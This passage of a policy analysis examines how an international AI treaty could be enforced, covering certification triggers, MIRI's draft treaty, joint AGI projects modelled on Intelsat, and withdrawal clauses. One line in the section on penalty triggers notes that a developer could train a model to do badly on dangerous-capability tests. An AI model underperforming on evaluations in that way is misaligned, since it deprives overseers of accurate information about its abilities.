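A trigger can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Western oil importers founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* explains that members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. They also agreed to cut consumption and share oil if the group, or any one member, lost 7 per cent of its supply. The IEA's executive director makes the finding that starts the sharing, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA marks 25th anniversary with expanded role*. Member governments then have a few days to stop it by a special majority.

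In its first fifty years the IEA never used the sharing system. During the Iranian revolution of 1979 the world lost only about 4 per cent of its oil supply, too little to set off the trigger, yet prices more than doubled. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA's Weakening System* explains why that could happen again. A country that loses one supplier buys from another at a higher price, and everyone then uses less. This spreads the shortage until no single country is missing 7 per cent, and the harm appears in the price, which the trigger does not measure.

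There were also doubts about the certification and the consequence. *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency*, from the US government's audit office (GAO), found data errors and no adequate way to settle disputes over the price of shared oil. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* (1990) predicted that Japan and Germany would probably balk if asked to share. Members have instead released oil from their stocks by agreement, first in January 1991. These releases have been more useful, but each one needs a new decision.

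### Fines that the European Commission never proposed

The European Union tells its members to keep budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. In November 2003 France and Germany were both over the limit, and the other finance ministers declined to take the next step towards penalties. After the Greek debt crisis, a 2011 regulation reversed the voting rule. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended a fine of 0.2 per cent of GDP for a euro country, the fine would stand unless a qualified majority of the other euro countries rejected it within ten days. A qualified majority means roughly 55 per cent of the states with 65 per cent of the population, so even a large country would need many others to vote against its fine.

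The Commission had still not imposed a fine for an excessive deficit when the EU revised the rules in 2024. In 2016 ministers found that Spain and Portugal had done too little to cut their deficits, and the Commission recommended fines of zero. When asked that year why France kept getting leeway, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, answered, "because it is France". The reversed vote made no difference because the Commission had to start the penalty and chose not to.

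Russia and China blocked the committee that supervised the sanctions, and the United States left the court without judges. The oil trigger measured supply when the damage was in the price, and the Commission was lenient. None of these four systems failed because the accused won the vote to stop a penalty. An AI treaty would therefore need to protect the certifying body and the people who carry out the penalty at least as carefully as the vote.

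### Which events could start a penalty for AI

A good event is one that outsiders can confirm without guessing at anyone's purpose. Four candidates fit the limits in MIRI's draft treaty:

- Refused access. Inspectors know when nobody has let them in, so this is the easiest event to certify. It also removes the accused's best tactic, since hiding the evidence brings the same penalty as the evidence would.
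- An undeclared cluster. Inspectors can count chips once they find them. But the draft's limit of 16 H100 chips is low enough that three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building exceed it, so a careless university could set off the trigger. The penalty should grow with the number of chips.
- A training run above the threshold. Inspectors would need records of what the chips did. Scher and colleagues make certification easier in two ways. They count operations by whichever of two methods gives the higher total, and they presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent.
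- A dangerous test result. This comes closest to the actual danger, but experts will disagree about what a result means, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the test.

A developer who has obeyed every rule may also get a dangerous result unexpectedly, so such a result would justify stopping the run but would be a poor reason to punish the country. Refused access is the best trigger for heavy penalties, because the government has to refuse deliberately and confirming the refusal takes very little technical judgment.

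### The emergency powers in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft lets its technical body act in two situations without waiting for the council. Under Article III, the body's director-general can make emergency changes to the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that owners must declare, and the boundaries of banned research. These changes last 30 days unless the council extends them. Under Article IV, when a model shows worrying abilities, the technical body can pause that model's training, or a whole class of training runs, until it considers them safe to continue.

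These powers can be used quickly, but they are weak against the United States and China. Either country can veto any decision of the technical body, so the United States could cancel an order to pause an American run. The power to pause also applies only to runs that inspectors are already watching. The draft relies on governments to report and shut down any secret runs they discover, which would do little to stop a run that the government itself had ordered.

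The 30-day limit is also a problem because a developer can wait for the old threshold to return, though a month is long enough to interrupt a run. Article III does not say whether the director-general may issue the same change again. The tighter threshold could instead stay in force until both countries voted to lift it, but then either could prolong an emergency that mainly hurt the other. A fixed period of six months, with the evidence published, would be a reasonable compromise.

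The draft also repeats the WTO's mistake of requiring consensus for appointments. The two countries must agree on the director-general, who serves a four-year term, and on the budget. If Washington refused to agree on a successor, there might be nobody left to use the emergency powers. To prevent this, the treaty could keep the old director-general in office until a new one takes over and renew last year's budget automatically.

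### A hidden data centre in Nevada

Suppose a treaty kept MIRI's limits but added a 35-member council and automatic penalties for refusing access. A panel of nine engineers, appointed in advance, has five days to certify a refusal. Once it does, the accused country loses its approvals for all training runs above 10²² FLOP. Fifteen days later, the other parties stop selling it AI chips and chipmaking machines, unless 18 council members, excluding the accused country, vote to prevent this.

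| Day | What happens | What the United States could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A whistleblower reports 1,000 hidden chips in a warehouse in Nevada, and inspectors ask to enter | Arrest the whistleblower or move the chips |
| 1 | The 24 hours for granting access run out | Open part of the building and argue that this counts as access |
| 6 | The panel certifies the refusal, and approvals for large American runs lapse | Put pressure on the panel beforehand, or keep training anyway |
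| 6–21 | The other members can vote to stop the trade penalty | Try to win 18 votes |
| 21 | Suppliers stop their shipments | Threaten the suppliers or offer to admit the inspectors |

The United States could intervene at every step, but from the second day doing nothing would no longer protect it. Its best legal chance would be the vote. Say that 14 members want the penalty, five side with Washington and the other 15 are afraid to take sides. Because the treaty requires 18 votes to stop the penalty, the United States would have to persuade 13 of those 15 to support it openly. If the treaty instead required 18 votes to start the penalty, their abstentions would be enough to block it.

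How votes are counted also affects how easily states can stop a penalty. At the International Maritime Organization, the 57 states that voted to postpone the shipping charge were only 45 per cent of the 127 that took part. A campaign with the same support would fail if stopping a penalty required a majority of all members.

The timetable is still too slow to stop the suspected run. A thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days to four weeks, so they might finish before the trade penalty began. Losing approvals on day six would probably hurt more, because it would halt lawful projects at every large American developer and give them a reason to press their government to open the warehouse. If the government told them to continue those projects, the inspectors already in their data centres would see the work.

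### False alarms

The most serious objection to automatic penalties is that they would sometimes punish the innocent. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites in a year and two are cheating. If the checks catch 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly accuse 1 per cent of honest sites, they will produce about ten false alarms and two true ones, and a trade embargo after every alarm would wreck the treaty.

A second check would remove most of the false alarms. If it were independent and as accurate as the first, about 16 true alarms would remain for every false one. The treaty could therefore require a developer to pause a run after one alarm, since the run can resume later, and reserve trade penalties for cases supported by two kinds of evidence. It could also compensate developers for mistaken pauses. The second check helps much less if both rely on the same satellite picture or the same informer,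 so the panel would have to check the source of each piece of evidence.

### Thresholds that technical change overtakes

A fixed compute threshold could fail as the IEA's 7 per cent threshold did. As algorithms improve, AI could become more dangerous without any training run reaching the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They also warn that new ways of prompting could make an old model much more capable without a new training run to trigger penalties.

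MIRI's draft has the technical body test models from permitted runs to see how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of computing. But a lasting change to the thresholds still needs both countries' consent. A drafter could reverse this default too, so that the limits fell on a schedule unless the members stopped them. If the limit fell by a factor of three each year, to match the estimate of algorithmic progress that MIRI cites, 10²⁴ FLOP would become about 10²² in four years. If progress turned out slower, that schedule would restrict a lot of harmless work, so a majority of the members should be able to halt it, but one country alone should not.

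### Pressure on the people who certify

A state that cannot win the vote will try to influence the certifying body. Juncker's answer about France shows that it may not even need to make a threat. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on individual judges of the International Criminal Court, which made it hard for them to use banks and American companies. Nine engineers whose careers depended on American firms could expect similar treatment.

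The treaty could give the engineers on the panel a single long term, so that nobody could reward or punish them with reappointment, and draw the panel for each case by lot from a much larger list. It would also help to ask the panel a narrow question. Certifying that the inspectors waited outside for 24 hours takes some courage, but much less than declaring that a superpower is building a forbidden weapon. If the panel missed its deadline, the inspectors' report could stand as the finding. The engineers would still not be safe, but threatening them would be less useful.

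### Members who ignore the penalty

A penalty can take effect in law and change very little in practice. Russia and China have treated the sanctions on Iran as if they did not exist, and the United States could treat a lapsed training approval the same way. Penalties should therefore depend on as few governments as possible. A worldwide ban on trade with the United States would fail at once, but a halt to exports of chipmaking machines would mainly require cooperation from the Netherlands and a handful of other suppliers.

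Those governments could copy the European Union's method from the steel dispute. If Dutch law already made export licences lapse when the panel certified a breach, sales would stop without a minister having to choose to defy Washington, and a minister would have to act publicly to restore them. American threats could still persuade the Dutch parliament to change the law. But repealing it would take time and attract attention, and the machines would stay in the Netherlands in the meantime.

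If the United States or China stayed out of the treaty, the parties could still agree to penalize that country automatically for a dangerous training run, as the middle-power draft proposes. But they would have to certify, without inspectors, that the run had happened, and the agreement would bind only the states imposing the penalties.

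## Putting development into a joint international project

Some researchers propose that states develop the most advanced AI together and ban that work everywhere else, much as the 1946 plan would have given dangerous atomic plants to an international authority. Under a treaty that relies on inspections and penalties, by contrast, a leading power trains its own models and other states have to catch it breaking the rules.

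If frontier models may be trained only inside a joint project, no state has a national programme to exempt from the rules. The United States, for example, couldn't excuse a separate training run by calling it military or too secret to inspect, because any run outside the project would be a breach whatever its purpose. But somebody still has to enforce the ban on outside training. A leading power could also get around the rules from inside the project by hosting the data centres, employing the engineers or deciding who gets an exception.

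### A world monopoly or a shared research centre

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the strictest version. Only one isolated, heavily guarded facility in the world would be allowed to train models above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit MIRI also chose two years later. It would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, the best model at the time, and build stronger ones only after showing these were safe. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger runs and would withhold AI chips from countries that stayed out. All members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines. *Taking control* (2023) also calls for MAGIC to be the world's only AGI project, under a global cap on computing.

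Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave political feasibility aside, and they give no voting rule. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a treaty for the ban, but it has two weaknesses. States would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States or China could veto any response. The agency that researched powerful AI would also decide when the ban could end, so its scientists would be judging whether their own work was safe enough to continue.

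A "CERN for AI" would support AI research without banning anything. It is named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose members share machines that few countries could afford alone. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution that would give leading researchers computing power and the freedom to work on trustworthy AI.

Seven European countries launched a joint laboratory in Paris on 2 December 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027. It is meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers. Its initial funding is small compared with the $1 trillion that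 Forethought expects the largest single training run to cost by the end of the decade if present trends continue. A laboratory like this may help its members catch up, but it can't hold the United States or China to any rule, because their own programmes continue outside it.

### Forethought's club of nine

Forethought's own proposal falls between these two. Like MAGIC, it bans training outside the project, but one country leads the project and existing companies do the work. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote it, calls it a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

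Five of the nine founders (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, because he thinks its absence would make China more likely to join. He presumes the United States would not accept China as a founder, but China could buy a share later. He admits the list is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

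Members could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only with the project's approval and under oversight to check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. Non-members that kept to the limit would receive part of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

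The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own the models they made. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. That would speed up AI development, which MAGIC is meant to slow down. MacAskill accepts this because a project far ahead of its rivals could stop for months at dangerous moments without losing its lead. He expects far more safety research to be possible once AI systems can do it themselves, so he would rather have the extra time then than now.

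Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt the weights of its models and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock a model unless six of the nine founders agreed.

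MacAskill would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, partly to keep routine decisions quick and partly because he thinks it would otherwise dominate AGI alone. In return for accepting some limits on its power, the United States would get its allies' money and researchers and a secure supply of chips. If that did not persuade it, the allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or close their markets to American AI. He thinks these threats would be more believable if governments expected superintelligence soon, because they would fear losing all power to whoever built it.

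He has since become less sure that a joint project is a good idea at all. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he now gives more weight to the possibilities that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons and that AI will speed up its own development less than he had feared.

### An exemption by simple majority

MacAskill's draft treaty lists the decisions that need two thirds of the votes. The list does not include approving a training run outside the project or changing the threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, so both would need only a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. The United States could let an American company train a model above the threshold at home, or raise the threshold for everyone, without the consent of any ally.

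The company would still have to accept oversight of whether its model could automate AI research. But enforcing the project's rules is a major decision, and the United States can block major decisions. As written, the treaty therefore contains the exemption that a joint project is supposed to rule out. A drafter could fix this by adding both decisions to the list.

### How the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat

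MacAskill chose Intelsat as his model because the leading power shared a technology it could have kept. The United States was well ahead in communications satellites in the early 1960s. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. According to Forethought, the United States decided to share before consulting its partners. It wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. It also needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and to allow ground stations on their territory.

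The interim agreement of 1964 gave the United States a majority of the votes. Its share was almost certainly 61.0 per cent, as stated in the treaty text (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966), rather than the 60.1 per cent given by Forethought. New members could take at most 17 per cent of the votes, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion. A starting share of 61.0 per cent could therefore fall no lower than 50.6, which guaranteed a permanent majority, while 60.1 could fall to 49.9. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

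In exchange for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. The members were to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and hoped to bring them into force a year later. But the interim terms would continue until new ones replaced them, so the United States lost nothing by delaying. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years later than the members had hoped.

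| Date | Event | American share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Interim agreement | 61%, with a guaranteed majority |
| 1973 | Permanent agreement takes effect | At most 40% |
| 1984 | The United States decides to allow competitors | About 24% |
| 2001 | Intelsat becomes a private company | Governments no longer vote |

Under the permanent agreement, INTELSAT (1971), COMSAT gave up management within six years. Each state had one vote in an assembly that could expel a member for breaking the rules, and the United States had no veto there. But the headquarters stayed in Washington, and the agreement did not apply to satellites that a state used only for national security. A member that wanted its own international system for ordinary calls had to consult the others first, but the assembly could only make recommendations. The parties stated in the preamble that they wanted a single global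 system, but any of them could leave it.

The United States used that freedom in November 1984, when Reagan (1984) formally determined that separate satellite systems were "required in the national interest". Its voting share depended on how much it used the satellites, and by the mid-1980s it had fallen to 24 per cent, according to *The New Cable-TV Act*, too little to block a two-thirds vote alone. The lost votes were probably not the main reason for the decision, since private companies had been asking for licences and Reagan's administration favoured competition in general. The first of the new global competitors, PanAmSat, began launching satellites in 1988.

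Congress then pressed Intelsat to privatise. The ORBIT Act of 2000 made Intelsat's licences to serve the American market depend on how it privatised. Satellite Today's *IPO Would Unshackle Intelsat From ORBIT Act* (2004) argues that this let the United States impose its will about public ownership on the other 145 member countries. However, Intelsat had already announced in 1999 that it would privatise. Hecker (2005), in *Telecommunications*, told Congress that Intelsat's own decision-makers had come to think an organisation of governments was too slow to compete. Intelsat became a private company in July 2001, and four investment firms bought it in January 2005.

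Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country may accept a smaller share of the votes over time. It is much weaker evidence that such a country will accept less power, because the United States kept control of its own market and the right to license rivals. The United States also knew in 1964 that its technological lead would shrink, so it gave up little by promising to reduce its voting share later. A country that reached AGI first might expect its lead to grow instead.

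MacAskill's draft treaty includes the same promise to renegotiate. Permanent terms are due within five years of the creation of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The draft has no provision for failed talks, and by then the United States could have very little reason to give anything up. A safer clause would cut the US share to 40 per cent on a fixed date, preferably before the project reached AGI, unless the other founders agreed to wait.

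### Could the United States seize the project?

The switches and the divided weights are there in case the United States takes over the project after it has created AGI, for example by sending federal agents into the American data centres the day after the best model is finished.

The stored copies of the model would be useless to them, because the United States holds one of the nine parts and would need five more. But the chips have to decrypt a model to run or train it. If the model is in use when the agents arrive, its weights are inside the building, protected only by the chips' own security, which a government with plenty of time could probably defeat. Splitting the weights therefore protects an idle model far better than one in use, and the project would presumably want to use its best model as soon as it had one.

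How much the switches would help depends on details MacAskill leaves open. A switch that cuts the power leaves the chips intact, so the host can reconnect them. A switch that needs a signal from abroad won't work if the host cuts the cable first. Chips that needed regular permission from the other founders to keep running would be harder to seize, because cutting the cable would shut them down. A switch that destroyed the chips would be even harder to get around, but a false alarm could cost the members hundreds of billions of dollars.

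The plan also doesn't specify how many leaders must agree to shut the project down. If any one of them can do it, New Zealand's prime minister could stop the project alone, and so could a hacker who breaks into the least secure of the nine leaders' offices. If all nine must agree, the United States can protect itself by refusing. Requiring about four of the eight founders other than the United States would be reasonable.

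MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse switches of this kind. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. The allies could then deny the United States the use of their chips, but not of its own.

Even a perfect lock on the weights would not stop the United States from training the model again. The contractors would probably be American companies with most of their staff in the United States, and the government could order them to work for it. If the original run took four months on all of the project's chips, a second run with the same code on the American half would take about eight months. The government could shorten that by taking over commercial data centres, which have no switches because they are not part of the project. Destroying the project's American chips would therefore slow a takeover but not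 prevent it.

The allies would have some protection that doesn't depend on switches. Any six of the eight other founders could unlock the stored model without the United States and run it in their own data centres. If they did, seizing the American sites would not give the United States sole control of AGI. The allies could also stop supplying chipmaking machines, but that would take months or years to matter because the chips already installed would keep working. In its study of Intelsat, Forethought left for future work the question of whether anyone could enforce such an agreement once one member had a decisive advantage.

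Hausenloy and colleagues would put the site in a neutral country, and suggest Singapore, which has good relations with both leading powers. The American or Chinese government would then have to attack another country to seize it. That is a much bigger step than sending federal agents to Texas, and other states could hardly mistake it for a domestic matter. But Singapore is a small island that paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022, partly because they use so much power, so the project would probably need several neutral hosts.

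### Would one project be too powerful, too slow or too leaky?

Whether a joint project concentrates power depends on what would happen without it. If the alternative is a project run by the US government alone, adding eight founders spreads power. MacAskill argues that countries afraid of each other will insist on checks, and that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy. He would also forbid the developers to make the AI loyal to any one country or person. But if the alternative is several well-regulated private companies, a joint project removes competitors that could have limited one another. MacAskill lists this among his main worries, and nobody has answered it convincingly.

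Intelsat's early record suggests that a joint project need not be very slow. The United States and its partners set it up within two years of the American law that proposed it. They aimed for basic global coverage by late 1967 and achieved it in 1969, a modest delay for a new technology. Most decisions were unanimous. Complaints about slow decisions came later, when Intelsat had private competitors. Slowness is part of MAGIC's purpose, and it does little harm as long as the ban on training outside the project holds. If someone evades the ban, the project could fall behind a less careful rival.

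Security is a harder problem. One reader of Forethought's Intelsat study objected that a project with many members could hardly stop its technology from spreading, and that this alone might make it undesirable. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that secrets can be kept, and cite the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the war with about 130,000 workers. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. American scientists also spied for the Soviet Union, so keeping allies out would not have been enough to prevent leaks.

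A better suggestion is that all members obey the ban and share the benefits, but only a small group of carefully vetted people see the most advanced research. One guarded project might also be easier to protect than a dozen companies. However, most members would have to trust what the project's staff told them about what they were building. Other states have much the same complaint about secret American and Chinese laboratories today.

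A club led by the United States could also drive China to build a rival. In 1971 the Soviet Union set up a competitor to Intelsat, Intersputnik, which stayed small. But the Soviet Union was behind in the technology and used long-distance links mostly within its own borders. China is much closer to the lead in AI and has more reason to fear being left out.

Even allies may resent a monopoly. NASA launched the Franco-German satellite Symphonie in 1974 only after requiring that it carry no commercial traffic in competition with Intelsat. The dispute helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane.

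MacAskill's plan rewards outsiders for staying within the limit by setting aside 10 per cent of the project's equity for all countries that do, half divided equally and half by population. With about 17 per cent of the world's people, China would receive a little under 1 per cent of the total equity. That seems a very small reward for giving up frontier training, even if the profits were enormous. China could buy more, but the United States would still have its majority. The nine founders together hold the two thirds of the votes needed to exclude a willing member, so they could keep China out altogether. MAGIC offers China a better deal on paper, since China could be a founder and the site would be neutral, but the United States would have to give up its lead to a body it did not control.

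If the United States or China stayed out, a joint project would not bind that country, so its developers could continue at home under its own rules. The remaining states could still share costs and research, as the seven European countries plan to do, but without that country's chips and engineers they would probably build a weaker competitor to its models.

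## Limiting withdrawal and deciding who enforces

A state that has accepted a treaty's other clauses can still leave it, usually on a few months' notice. It can also stay in but exempt itself from part of the treaty, stop funding it, or stop carrying it out. The other parties then have to decide who may respond and how.

### Getting out while staying in

A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change a clause for itself. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they would defeat its purpose. In 1988 the United States joined the Genocide Convention on condition that no state could sue it under the convention at the International Court of Justice without its consent. Yugoslavia tried to sue in 1999 over NATO's bombing, and the Court dismissed the case within weeks.

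MIRI's draft treaty has no article on reservations, so the United States could try to exempt its military data centres when it signs. A sentence forbidding reservations would prevent that, though a state can do much the same through its own laws, as Congress did with challenge inspections.

A rich member can also weaken a treaty body by not paying its dues. By the late 1990s the United States owed the UN more than $1 billion by the UN's count. In 1999 Congress agreed to pay $926 million in return for reforms, and a year later the other members cut the American share of the budget from 25 to 22 per cent. Under MIRI's draft, only the United States and China would pay at first, and a member that doesn't pay keeps its vote. If the United States stopped paying, either inspections would be cut back or China would fund the inspectors in Texas, which Americans would be unlikely to accept. A charge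 on each AI chip, collected at the factory, would be harder for either government to withhold, since most of the factories are in Taiwan.

Russia stopped meeting some of its obligations under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, without withdrawing from it. In February 2023 it suspended its part in inspections and data exchanges but promised to stay within the limits, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. The United States called this legally invalid, then withheld its own data and kept Russian inspectors out. The treaty stayed in force for three more years without inspections.

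An AI treaty should treat a suspended inspection as a refused one, so that any automatic penalties apply. It should also limit how parties may retaliate against a breach. Under general treaty law, a serious breach by one party can entitle the others to suspend the treaty. If China responded to an American breach by dropping its own training limits, both countries would be running forbidden projects. The treaty should let China stop trading with the United States while still holding it to those limits.

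### The terms of withdrawal

The NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and MIRI's draft all let a state leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests.

| | NPT | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI's draft, Article XV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 months | 90 days | 12 months |
| Who receives it | The other parties and the UN Security Council | The same, plus the treaty's executive council and the UN secretary-general | The technical body |
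| Must the state give reasons? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What it must do before leaving | Nothing more | Nothing more | Give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |
| What still applies afterwards | General international law | General international law, including the older ban on using chemical weapons | "Protective Actions" by the parties if it works towards superintelligence |

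Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duty to give up chips goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. A small country that imported its chips might comply. The United States would have to ship abroad or destroy most of the world's AI computing power, including machines its banks and hospitals use. It would also keep its council seat during the year of notice, so it could veto the technical body's decisions about its own chips. A treaty should at least end a member's vote on the day it gives notice.

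The duty is worth having even if a superpower would ignore it. Without it, the United States could lawfully withdraw with its data centres intact. A hundred thousand H100s, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Under Article XV, a government that kept its chips would arguably not have withdrawn lawfully, and the other parties would have a clear breach to act on.

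How much notice a party should give before withdrawing is disputed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months, which is shorter than the notice required by roughly seven in ten of the international agreements in an earlier study. Finke considers a non-party that suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so parties could leave the treaty before the non-party finished. But four months would also give the other parties very little time to persuade a leading power to stay, or to prepare for its departure if they failed.

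Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally can't leave a treaty that has no such clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. North Korea tried to leave the UN's covenant on civil and political rights in 1997, was told that it could not without every other party's consent, and later resumed reporting under it. But that covenant had little power over North Korea. A leading AI power would probably either refuse to sign a treaty it could never leave or sign it and then break it.

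### What states have done with exit clauses

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, after inspectors asked to see two undisclosed sites, but suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, blaming American hostility and an IAEA resolution, and claimed it had to give only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Many states don't recognise the withdrawal, but their objection has not led North Korea to give up any weapons.

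The United States has used these clauses more often. In 2002 it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, so that it could build such defences. It left the INF Treaty in August 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. It had used the required six months' notice period to prepare, and 16 days after leaving it tested a missile that the treaty had banned.

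In 2020 the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory, again citing Russian violations. A law passed by Congress required 120 days' warning before the president gave notice, but the administration did not follow it. More than 30 states stayed in and kept flying, but Russia left a year later. An AI treaty could collapse faster, because obeying a ban on dangerous training puts a state at a disadvantage if a rival ignores it.

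New START ended without either side withdrawing. It allowed a single five-year extension, which the two sides used in 2021. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits informally for another year, and Trump called this a "good idea". *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied and that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, an American official, said on 17 February that he knew of no agreement to keep to them, RFE/RL's *New START* reported.

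An expiry date lets a leading power leave a treaty without giving notice or a reason. Finke still recommends one for AI. His treaty would end after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing its limits or extended it by two years. The expiry date would make the treaty easier to join, but either leading power could end it by declining to agree. A safer version would keep the limits in force until a majority voted to lift them.

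Iran has so far used its right to leave the NPT only as a threat. In 2025 the threat failed to deter Britain, France and Germany from restoring UN sanctions, as Edriss Abadi notes in the proceedings from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. In September 2026 Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said the decision on withdrawal would depend on Washington's behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). By 23 November parliament had several withdrawal bills ready, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). The foreign ministry said the same day that Iran had not decided, according to RT's *МИД Ирана* (2026).

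Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the Iranian parliament's security committee, said that Iran should leave the NPT only once it had a nuclear weapon, and that merely announcing its departure could bring further harm, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). A state that wanted superintelligence could likewise train its model in secret and give notice afterwards. A notice period helps only if it also brings in more inspectors, with the right to examine what the state did while it was a member. In 2009 the UN Security Council affirmed that a state leaving the NPT remains responsible for its earlier violations, and an AI treaty should hold departing states responsible in the same way.

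### Enforcement by any party

Once a state has left or openly broken MIRI's treaty, enforcement depends mainly on Article XII. It lets any party take Protective Actions without anyone's permission when it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to. Outside emergencies, the party must first try milder steps, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If they fail, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre.

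The draft sets several conditions:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must spare civilians where practical.
- The attacker may not use it to take territory or resources or to change the government.
- The attacker must publish a statement naming the target and what would make it stop.
- It must stop once the treaty's bodies certify that the dangerous work has ended, or once the other side has given up or destroyed the chips.

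The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. The council reviews each action afterwards and can reprimand the attacker or call for sanctions.

The council's consensus rule protects its two members here too. If the United States bombed a data centre near Lyon by mistake, France would have no vote and the United States could block any finding against itself. China could do the same. The two could agree to condemn Brazil for a reckless attack, but neither would have to accept a judgment on its own attacks, so the check on each would be whatever the other was willing to do alone.

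Article XII also covers states that have left or never joined, so on paper it would still apply to an absent United States. But a state outside the treaty has not promised to refrain from retaliating, and few governments could act against a superpower. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither did. Israel and the United States did bomb Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Sabotage is a more plausible threat to a leading power because it is easier to deny and less likely to kill anyone. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. Only a few states could sabotage a well-guarded American or Chinese data centre, and the most likely are the United States and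 China themselves.

### The defence of Article XII

Scher and colleagues argue that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty says. They say that writing down the right to do so makes the consequences of cheating clearer and allows conditions to be placed on that right. They also hope the draft's short deadlines for handling complaints will persuade states to wait for a ruling before acting.

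The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* (2025) says that superpowers would have to stop too, in answer to the charge that the treaty would restrain only the weak. It compares the treaty to a wartime alliance of rivals, such as the one between Churchill and Stalin, rather than to an effort to keep dangerous technology from terrorists and small states.

The comparison better explains why the two might sign than what would hold them to the agreement. Churchill and Stalin had an enemy outside the alliance, whereas here the two main allies are themselves the most likely builders of superintelligence. According to the essay, superintelligence also "cannot be addressed through deterrence", because some actors are too attracted by the prize. But Scher and colleagues, from the same team, call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". If the essay is right about those actors,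 and one of them governs a leading power, the threat in Article XII would fail to deter that power when the treaty needed it to.

### The law on force and the risk of war

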